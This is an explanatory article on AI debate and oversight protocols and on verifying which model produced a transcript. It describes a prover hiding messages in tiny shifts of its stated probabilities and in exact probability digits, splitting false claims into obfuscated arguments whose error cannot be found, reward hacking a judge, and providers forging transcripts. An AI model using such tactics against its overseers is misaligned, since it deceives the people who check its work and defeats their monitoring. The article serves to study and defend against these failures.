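1. The prover states the probability that the next entry is yes, given the entries it depends on. For an ordinary step, such as an addition, each bit of the result has a probability of 0 or 1.
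2. Each side asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. The entry is yes if the result is no larger than the stated probability. For example, 0.62 and 0.55 add up to 1.17, which leaves 0.17. If the prover stated 0.70, the entry is yes.
4. The opponent either lets the debate continue or stops it to challenge the stated probability.
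5. After a challenge, the verifier collects r = 192d² ln 100 judgements on that step alone. It rejects the prover's claim if the share of yes answers differs from the stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise accepts it.
6. If the opponent never stops the debate, the verifier takes the last entry as the answer.

The joint draw stops the prover from stating an honest 70% and then writing "yes" every time. The result is random as long as at least one copy picks its number at random, because neither knows the other's number. An operator who controls both models could also supply the random numbers. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) gives code for a version like this, in which the draw is a fixed part of the protocol.

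One check is enough because a dishonest prover has only two options. If it misstates a probability by a lot, an honest opponent will almost certainly notice and stop the debate, and the verifier's sample will probably confirm the error. If it keeps every misstatement below 1/d, it has in effect run the same computation with slightly different readers. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the final probability by at most K/d, or 1/150. Small misstatements therefore can't add up as they did in the contract, but the check must be very strict when K is large.

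Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with their caffeine review. Suppose the prover leaves out a study because of its methods and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it clearly flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4.

The raters are therefore testing the prover's estimate of human opinion. If 95% of them agreed that the study was flawed, the prover would lose, even though nearly all of them supported its decision to leave the study out. It would lose because the rest of the calculation relies on the stated probabilities, and a stated probability of 75% would have kept a bad study in a quarter of the runs.

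The paper's Theorem 6.2 gives the overall guarantee. If a claim is true, an honest prover wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. The prover wins at most 40% of the time if the claim is false and the opponent is honest. These odds are modest partly because the computation itself may give the wrong answer a third of the time. The 40% limit for false claims is the sum of that third, 1/150 for small misstatements, and 6% for unlucky samples.

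Irving explained that these probabilities of success only need to exceed one half. Repeating the debate can then raise them. For example, if the two sides hold 101 independent debates and the verifier goes with the majority, the chance of a correct verdict rises from 60% to about 98%.

### Why "constant" can mean 20 million judgements

For a fixed K, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the transcript. In this sense the human effort is constant, but the constant can be enormous. With K = 1, d is 150, so the published formula gives

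r = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million judgements of a single step.

In the caffeine example, about 20 million raters would have to judge whether one study is clearly flawed. The prover would win only if between 74.8% and 75.2% of them said yes. With K = 10, the number of raters rises to 2 billion.

The standard for the debaters is just as strict. To be safe from a mistaken challenge, an honest prover has to predict the share of yes answers to within 1/(8d), which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the proof, each debater gets this accuracy by simulating 192d² ln(100T) judgements per step, or about 60 million per step for a transcript of 10,000 steps. A language model could state a probability directly, but the theorem gives no reason to think its estimate would be accurate enough.

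These constants made the proof work, but nobody has to use them in practice. Most of the verifier's 20 million judgements serve to keep the risk of an unlucky sample below 1 in 50. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper statistical bound that Holland and colleagues use for the same protocol, shows that about 3.3 million are enough. Relaxing the precision from 150K to 20K as well reduces the number to about 59,000. True claims would then win at least 59% of the time and false ones at most 44%, so repeating the protocol would still distinguish them. But 59,000 expert opinions on one step is still far too many for almost any purpose.

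Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also had Lean check the main theorem. The Lean version has different constants, and they advise readers to trust those if in doubt. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol is correct and counts queries to the oracle, but not other computation. It also defines K for one particular input instead of for every possible input. This change is useful because a contract with clear wording can have a much smaller K than one full of borderline clauses.

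The number of judgements in the formula grows with K² because doubling K requires halving the margin of error, which takes four times as many readers. Doing the whole computation once takes at most T judgements, so as T increases, the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T.

A close vote is right on this boundary. If n readers are almost evenly divided, K is about 0.8√n, so K² grows in proportion to n. For the close vote of 1,000 readers, the published formula requires about 12 billion judgements to settle a challenge, although the verifier could ask all 1,000 people instead. Even with K = 1, the published constants save effort only if the computation involves more than about 20 million judgements.

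A developer could reduce the cost by training a model to imitate human raters and querying it 20 million times. Developers already use such models, called reward models, to train other systems. But the theorem would then apply to the reward model's judgements, including any mistakes it has learned.

### Judges who make the same mistake

A stochastic oracle allows for readers who disagree, but the theorem still defines the correct result by what they tend to say. Suppose an appendix to the grant defines "a course of treatment" as a single dose, and 90% of readers overlook it. An honest prover would state a probability of 90% at step 4, and the verifier's sample would confirm it. The record would pass even though the clinic would still owe $8,280. More readings would only give a more precise estimate of the share of readers who overlook the appendix.

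Taking a majority helps when people make independent mistakes. If each reader has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of nine readers is right about 98% of the time. But if each reader has only a 10% chance of noticing the appendix, the majority of nine is right only about 0.1% of the time, far less often than a single reader. Rephrasing the question, which Chen and colleagues also suggest, might help more. Asking "How does the grant define a course of treatment?" could lead readers to the appendix.

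Shared mistakes are a realistic concern. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in overseeing AI models. Training could make the problem worse. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss this problem for AI agents that do safety research. They define *fuzzy tasks* as tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that optimisation will concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training a prover to win debates would create the same pressure.

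Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute propose a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The opponent may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace people's answers with any others. If the prover can still win, its argument doesn't depend on people being right about any such set.

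The set would be too large to write down, so the proposal uses a saved copy of the opponent to decide during the debate whether a given question belongs to the set. The operator rewinds the copy after each question. The verifier also tests the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

This gives the opponent a lot of power. The question about the wording of the clinic's grant is one among millions, so the opponent can easily include it in the set and answer no. The prover could then win only with other evidence, such as the grant office's past payments for second doses, and the opponent could try to reject that too. A commenter on the post similarly objects that the questions relevant to any one claim may be such a small share of the total that the opponent can overrule the answers to all of them.

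The fraction ε also depends on which questions it is measured over. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong, a difficulty the post acknowledges. If ε is instead measured over the questions that come up in debates between trained models, the developers can at least see those questions, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

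It is also unclear how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion is to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. This would help with the clinic's grant, because a team with a week to read it would presumably find the appendix. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. This gives the largest safety margin at which the system is still useful, but that margin may be smaller than the actual rate of human error.

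### Hidden messages in accurate probabilities

Even if people judge every step well and the verdict is correct, the prover has some freedom in how it argues for it. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A prover can win honestly while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, although nobody asked what caused the damage. A prover could use this freedom to influence the verifier's later decisions.

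Their paper applies this idea to the protocol for uncertain judgements. The prover knows whether a hidden fact is true. If it is, the prover raises all the stated probabilities by a small amount Δ, and if not, the prover lowers them all by Δ. These shifts slightly change how often yes appears in the transcript, so the transcript carries information about the hidden fact.

If Δ is less than 1/(16d), the shifts barely affect the verdict. With K = 1, this threshold is about 0.04 percentage points. When Δ is below the threshold and the opponent is honest, the prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's own probability of outputting yes. The information in the transcript still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit set by the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact.

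The result is purely mathematical, and the guaranteed leak is slow for a shift of this size. With K = 1 and Δ at its limit, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The proof also assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%, so arithmetic steps would not count. A transcript with 10,000 real judgements might therefore leak very little in this way, although the theorem gives only a minimum for the leak.

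A stated probability can reveal much more than the yes-or-no entry drawn from it. If the opponent stops the debate, the verifier sees the disputed probability, and Holland and colleagues show that its exact value can reveal the hidden fact completely. For example, 70.0001% could encode one answer and 69.9999% the other. Anyone who publishes a transcript with its probabilities should probably round them first. Holland and colleagues mention changing the precision of the reports as a possible remedy, but note that its effects on correctness and disclosure would need separate analysis.

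The remedy they do analyse adds a challenge in which the opponent claims that the prover's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps, even if each one is close enough to pass on its own. The verifier then samples judgements on all W steps and adds up the differences. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a constant shift builds up, so this test can detect shifts as small as 1/(d√W). An honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a prover that keeps shifting its probabilities by at least this amount wins less than 1% of the time.

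To detect a shift of 1/(16d), the verifier has to examine 256 steps. With K = 1 and the paper's constants, that takes about 11 billion judgements. A prover could also avoid detection by alternating upward and downward shifts in a pattern that the intended reader knows, because the differences would then cancel in the sum. Holland and colleagues accept that their guarantee limits only the strategy they studied and doesn't make transcripts confidential.

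## Long arguments whose errors cannot be located

The debate protocols described so far need an honest opponent who can find a faulty step. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this can fail. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often break a false claim into many plausible parts without either side knowing which part was false. In this *obfuscated arguments problem*, the honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the mistake.

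### Knowing that there is an error but not where

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two undisclosed primes. A prover who wants to deny that it has any prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number this large.

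The opponent can still be sure that factors exist, because there are quick tests for whether a number is prime. For any odd prime n, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 can't be prime, but this calculation doesn't show that its factors are 3 and 5.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge. The opponent can explain that finding factors is very hard, so a failure to find one proves little. But an expert in another subject may distrust an argument because of long experience with similar problems, and that experience is much harder to explain to a judge.

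They also give a general recipe for building such arguments. The prover picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many rounds, it has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

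A version in formal logic shows how well this can hide an error. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. The prover asserts A and also "A implies F". The second assertion is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To defend A, the prover picks another unsettled statement, B. It asserts that B implies A, and that "B implies A" itself implies A. Again, if A is false, exactly one of these is false. After ten rounds of splitting, the prover has 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

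### Why each part looks true

Suppose an argument has 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nothing distinguishes it from the rest. Each subclaim is then 99.9% likely to be true. An opponent who has to challenge one subclaim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one, no better than a verifier who picks at random. Either would have to examine 950 subclaims to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

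We can also infer very little about the whole argument from the individual probabilities. If each of 1,000 subclaims is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true could be anywhere from 0% to 99.9%. It is 0% if exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is always false, about 37% if the subclaims are independent, and 99.9% if they are always true or false together.

An honest argument can look the same as an obfuscated one, because a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains a mistake but is too long for anyone to find it. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Checking a few steps is unlikely to distinguish them, since all the steps in the honest argument and nearly all the steps in the obfuscated one are correct.

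Errors were hard to locate in the physics debates. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano give examples from these debates but no success rates, so we know that people can make such arguments but not how often they work.

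### When the opponent can no longer recompute the steps

Barnes and Christiano proposed rules for debates between models that let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, but debaters could still make long arguments whose errors couldn't be located. The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem by making the prover write out every step of an agreed computation. The prover then can't choose how to break up its claim, and an opponent can find any error by rerunning the computation, without special insight.

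This only works if the prover can write the whole transcript. A quick primality test on RSA-2048 produces a manageable transcript, and the opponent can recompute all of it. But trying every possible divisor up to the number's square root takes about 10^308 steps, which is too many for anyone to write down.

It also fails if the opponent can't recompute the steps. "This range contains no prime factor" may be a single line in an argument, but checking it can be as hard as factoring the number.

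*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, formalizes the problem with two oracles. One represents human judgement. The other represents shortcuts that an AI model has learned, and can answer more questions than people can. Either oracle can answer "I don't know". Each answer from the model's oracle can be expanded into steps that people can judge, but the number of steps may be very large.

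Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify. The full transcript would have a million steps. If the opponent can identify a faulty step, the prover can write only its own 1,000 steps and then expand the disputed one, for a total of 2,000. But if the model's oracle answers "I don't know" to every question in the transcript, the prover can make up all the answers. If just one is wrong, the opponent cannot tell which step to dispute and may have to expand all 1,000, which brings the total back to about a million.

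The post explores a way to expose such a prover. In the factoring example, the opponent can pick two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the prover whether a given range contains a factor of the product. The opponent knows the answer, so it can catch a prover that only pretends to know. This works only if the opponent can create problems with known answers and the prover cannot tell them from the real ones.

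The opponent can't always create a test problem whose answer it knows. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number that is very hard to work backwards from. If the problem is to find an input that gives one fixed number, the opponent can't create an example without solving the problem. It can do so if it is allowed to choose the number, by picking an input and calculating the result. The prover could also admit that it doesn't know the answers to the test problems. In a discussion of the post, one of its writers conceded that they didn't know how to show formally that the test problems were similar enough for this admission to count against the prover.

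### Prover-estimator debate

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate. In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed a partial solution. The opponent, now called the *estimator*, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the error. The prover has to show that these estimates are wrong.

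In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate about a yes-or-no claim goes like this:

1. The prover states whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
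4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the original claim. On average, the prover gains if the estimate has moved in the direction it predicted, and loses if it has moved the other way.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets an initial reward, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer.

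A single round with the 1,000 subclaims shows why hiding the error no longer helps. The estimator treats the main claim as false and exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so it assigns every subclaim a 99.9% probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim and challenges its 99.9% as too low, and a person judges the subclaim. The prover gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the subclaim is true and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so its average gain is zero.

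If the prover could find the false subclaim, it could do better by saying that 99.9% is too high for that one. But the estimator can also use the prover's abilities, so it could find the same subclaim and lower its estimate.

### Why the argument has to be stable

This protection also disadvantages honest provers. Suppose the main claim and all 1,000 subclaims are true, but the estimator still claims that one unknown subclaim is false. The honest prover can pick any subclaim and gain 0.001, only slightly more than the dishonest prover's average of zero. Detecting that difference would take on the order of 1,000 debates, by which point people could have checked every subclaim.

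The protocol works better if no conclusion depends on a few exact details. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument *ρ-stable* if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold however the mistakes are linked, whereas the limit on K in the protocol for uncertain judgements assumed independent answers. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

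Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 200 of 300 studies support the drug, 50 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To deny the claim completely, an estimator would therefore have to give the supporting studies an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. An honest prover could then pick the study with the worst estimate and gain at least 0.25. The conclusion can change with certainty when ε is 25%, so ρ is 4.

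An argument in which all 1,000 subclaims have to be true has a ρ of 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Many mathematical proofs are like this, and so is the clinic's bill on a smaller scale. If a prover has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated arguments for a false claim.

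A prover can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. For example, a code reviewer who can't find a bug may still ask for tests of the parts where bugs seem likely. With enough tests, the argument that the code is correct doesn't depend on any single test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check proofs of mathematical subclaims and reserving prover-estimator debate for less precise claims.

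### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares the average rewards of honest and dishonest provers in a debate with d levels of subclaims. If a prover can answer all of its own subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

(its share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

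where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. This second guarantee doesn't need stability. An unstable argument can make an honest prover lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest prover receives a reward of at least 1/4,096, while one that is right 80% of the time receives at most 1/5,120 plus η. Training that maximises the reward should therefore favour correct answers. If each claim has ten subclaims, a simple recursive debate might need about 100,000 (10^5) repetitions before the opponent found a hidden flaw by chance. In prover-estimator debate, the comparable figure is about 1,024 (4^5).

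The estimator's work could cancel out this saving. The theorem's upper bound on this work is proportional to 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. Distinguishing the two provers above requires η below about 1/20,000, which multiplies the bound by another 400 million. A real estimator might need much less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

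It also doesn't provide a practical way to build the estimator, because the proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the problems where debate would be useful. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way. Even then, the guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, so the verdict in any one debate can still be wrong.

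The original proof contained an error. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance of one subclaim given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and joined the paper for its July 2026 version. The new definition, given above, uses each subclaim's overall probability.

### Experiments with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, starting both from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final claims in place of people. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned to match the judges' labels in every round, and the prover learned to earn more reward in every fifth round.

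Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

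Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But the 1B prover hardly changed during training, so it barely responded to the incentives. A simpler explanation is that these models were too weak to split up claims or judge them. The debates were also short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

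Other training results are more encouraging about debate in general. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. When they trained a single model to score well with the judge, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, both reward and accuracy rose. This is evidence that an opponent can stop a model from exploiting a judge's weaknesses, at least on these problems, but it doesn't show what happens when the opponent can't find the error.

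No published experiment seems to have yet trained models to make obfuscated arguments and measured how often an opponent or estimator can defeat them. Guan and Hou recommend getting the estimator to give reliable probabilities and the prover to write coherent subclaims before testing long arguments with hidden flaws. Factoring problems could be a convenient start because the experimenters could choose the primes and would therefore know which subclaim was false.

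## Confirming that the claimed model produced the transcript

A provider can run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and an employee can edit a transcript before an investigator sees it. Checking the steps won't detect either, because a step's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. An auditor can have the provider commit to the transcript, can rerun the model, or can ask for a cryptographic proof, with each option requiring more computation than the one before.

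### Committing to the record

A *hash function* turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one. A company could hash a transcript and send the hash to a regulator the same day. If anyone later changed even a comma in the transcript, its hash would no longer match the one the regulator received.

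With a single hash, the company has to reveal the whole transcript to prove what one line was. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, avoids this. Here is one for the first four steps of the clinic's bill, where H is the hash function and + joins two strings:

```
a = H("1. 36 patients need a second dose")
b = H("2. The clinic gives 276 doses")
c = H("3. The doses cost $8,280")
d = H("4. The grant's wording covers second doses")

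e = H(a + b)
f = H(c + d)

root = H(e + f)
```

The company gives the verifier only the root. To open step 2 later, it reveals the text of that step and the hashes a and f. The verifier then does three things:

1. Hash the text to get b.
2. Hash a and b together to get e.
3. Hash e and f together, and compare the result with the root.

If the company now claims that step 2 contained 286, the verifier gets a different b, and so a different e and a different root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to each opening. For a transcript of about a million entries, the company reveals 20 hashes per opening, or 640 bytes. This suits cross-examination, because the verifier can open only the disputed step and its dependencies. Each entry should include its list of dependencies, or the company could change the list afterwards.

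Short entries need extra protection, because anyone who receives hash a can hash "35 patients need a second dose", then try 36, and so on until the result matches. The company can prevent this by adding a random string to each entry before hashing it, and revealing that string only when it opens the entry.

A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since the verifier received the root, but not who wrote the record or what happened to it before then. The provider's software should therefore send the verifier the root as soon as the model finishes.

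### Why a rerun may not match

A verifier who has the model's weights can run the same text through a trusted copy. The copy can produce different tokens even if the claimed model produced the transcript, because rounding errors in addition can differ between runs.

For example, if we add 0.1 to 10²⁰, rounding removes the 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ therefore comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

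The order of additions varies between chips and can also change on a single machine. Servers process requests from many users in one batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines identifies varying batch size as the main reason that identical prompts get different answers.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost the same score. The model then computes every later token from a different text. The verifier avoids this by feeding in the transcript's own tokens instead of generating new ones, so it can test each token separately. Software that always adds in the same order can remove the differences themselves, provided that both sides use the same model, program and type of chip. Otherwise the verifier has to allow for small differences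 in the scores.

### Setting a tolerance

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks which model was used by comparing values computed inside the network. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares its values with the recorded ones.

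A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. With the number format that most providers use, the check passes if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close on average. The researchers chose this threshold from experiments in which runs with the claimed model and prompt differed in at most 28 exponents across different chips and software. When they secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did.

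*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on computers its developers didn't control. They used TOPLOC to check the text those computers produced, and checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. They could also check only a random selection and penalise cheats, because contributors didn't know which batches would be checked. Random checks work well for policing a supplier, but an investigator who cares about one particular transcript has to rerun that transcript.

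TOPLOC has a serious gap for this purpose, because it shows that the right model processed the text but not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can run any text through the right model once and record matching values. An employee who changes 286 doses to 276 could do the same with the altered text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a provider could generate the text with a small model and use the large one only to compute the values. They also expect small changes to the prompt or the weights to be harder to detect.

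Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes most of this gap by testing the choice of each token. For each possible next token i, common software calculates

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the network's score, gᵢ is a random number and T, the temperature, sets how much the randomness counts. The token with the highest z wins. If the verifier knows the seed that produced the random numbers, it can recalculate every z and measure how far the transcript's token falls below the winner.

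Suppose the verifier's copy of the model gives "276" a z of 14.02 and "286" a z of 14.01. A transcript with "286" is then only 0.01 off, which rounding could explain. If "286" had a z of 9, somebody probably changed the text or used another model. The verifier first measures, on trusted hardware, how large the gaps get when the claimed model is used and the text is unchanged.

Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps almost perfectly distinguished a full model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. But widening the tolerance to cover more of the hardware an honest provider might use also makes changes to the model or its settings harder to detect. When the researchers allowed two types of chip, they had trouble detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one of their models.

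An average is also a poor way to find an edit, because three altered numbers barely change it in a transcript of several thousand tokens. An investigator looking for edits should examine the largest individual gaps. Someone other than the provider should also supply the seed. Otherwise, the provider could try a thousand seeds and keep the one that produces the most convenient reading of the grant, and the rerun would still match.

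### Settling a dispute between two computers

Some verifiers can't run the model at all. In the early 2010s, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed *refereed delegation* for this situation. A client gives the same program to two or more computers. If their outputs differ, a referee with very little computing power works out which is wrong. The client gets the right output as long as at least one computer is honest.

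The original method uses binary search to find the first step where the two runs differ, and the referee then recomputes only that step. The search is much like the halving protocol for debate, but it uses hashes in place of the full states.

A single step of a language model is still a lot of work, because each token takes a full run of the network. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, narrow the dispute further, to one operation inside the network, such as one matrix multiplication. They designed the method mainly for disputes about training, but it also covers running a model. Suppose one computer writes 276 in step 2 of the clinic's bill, and the other writes 286. Their texts match up to that token, so the dispute is about one run of the network:

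1. Each computer lists the operations in that run and sends a hash of each one, which covers the type of operation, its inputs and its outputs.
2. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and both computers reveal the details of that operation.
3. If they name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the model's specification.
4. If their inputs differ, each must show where its input came from. For a weight, it opens the relevant entry in a hash tree of the agreed weights. For a result of an earlier operation, the referee looks at that operation, on which the two computers agree.
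5. If only their outputs differ, the referee gets the inputs and recomputes the operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources it would take to run the model.

The results must match exactly, because two honest computers that round differently would end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote versions of the common operations that always add numbers in the same order. On one high-end chip, these nearly doubled the time it took to run Llama 3.1 8B. They work only on a single chip and with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower than those most providers use. Since at least two computers have to do the work, the total computing time was roughly four times that of one ordinary run.

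The method fails if all the computers are dishonest. If they all return the same wrong output, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues also warn about related faults, which can occur when two providers rent machines from the same data centre.

### Proving the computation

A provider can attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the text, and a verifier can check the proof without the model's weights. This doesn't require a second computer or a trusted one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, also called Sable.

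The method uses two commitments. The first fixes the model's weights, and the developer publishes it when releasing the model. The second fixes the intermediate values of one run, about 83 billion for a text of 4,096 tokens. The proof shows that these values follow from the committed weights, the prompt and a random seed, and that they lead to the text the verifier received. The seed depends on a random number that the client supplies. The proof also shows that the model stopped where its settings required, so a provider can't cut an answer short.

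The proof relies on encodings that spread out errors, like those behind the PCP theorem. Such methods failed for transcripts with human judgements because an oracle's answers have no formula. They work here because every operation in a neural network has a formula, including the operations that produce the model's opinion about the grant.

### How sumcheck works

Most of a network's work is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. *Sumcheck* is a protocol that lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. A very small case shows the idea. Take

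g(x, y) = 5 + 3x + 2xy,

and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 28 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 5, 5, 8 and 10, so the claim is true. The verifier can confirm it like this:

1. The prover adds up the two cases for y and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 10 + 8x. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 10 and 18, and sees that they add up to 28.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7. The formula gives 66, so the prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 66.
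3. The prover sends g(7, y) as a formula in y, which is 26 + 14y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 26 and 40, and sees that they add up to 66.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4. The formula gives 82. The verifier calculates g(7, 4) itself and also gets 82.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 30. It has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 30, such as 11 + 8x. The true formula is 10 + 8x, and two different lines cross at most once, so a random x will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim. At x = 7, for example, it must claim 67 instead of 66. The same thing happens in the next round, and the verifier detects the false claim in the last calculation.

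Each variable takes one round, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) puts the chance that a false claim survives at no more than μn/|F|, where n is the number of variables, μ is the highest power of any variable and |F| is how many numbers the verifier chooses from. Solberg calculates a chance of about 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, or one in 10³¹.

The verifier still needs one value of g at the end. In Sable, that value depends on the weights and the intermediate results, and the prover obtains it from the commitments, along with evidence that it is correct. Operations such as rounding don't reduce neatly to sums and products, so the prover shows that each of their input-output pairs appears in a fixed table. The prover also derives the random choices from a hash of its earlier messages, whose output it can't predict or control. The prover and verifier therefore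 don't need to exchange messages back and forth, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

### Why every bit has to match

These proofs use exact equations between whole numbers, so a value that is nearly right fails. Ordinary inference (running a trained model) doesn't have one exact result, because the result depends on the order of additions.

Solberg therefore defines a version of each model that uses only integers and rounds by fixed rules. The proof applies only to this version, so the provider has to serve it to users, although it performs slightly worse than the original. In a test on Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32.5 billion parameters, had the same most likely next token as the original at 86% of positions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the integer version scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original.

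### What a proof costs

Solberg measured Sable on one high-end graphics card and checked the proofs on a single core of an ordinary processor:

| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 93 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 s | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |

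The first proof in the table costs about 6 cents at public prices. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable was 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token on Qwen2.5-32B. Some of that gain comes from a faster chip, and zkLLM also keeps the weights secret, which Sable doesn't.

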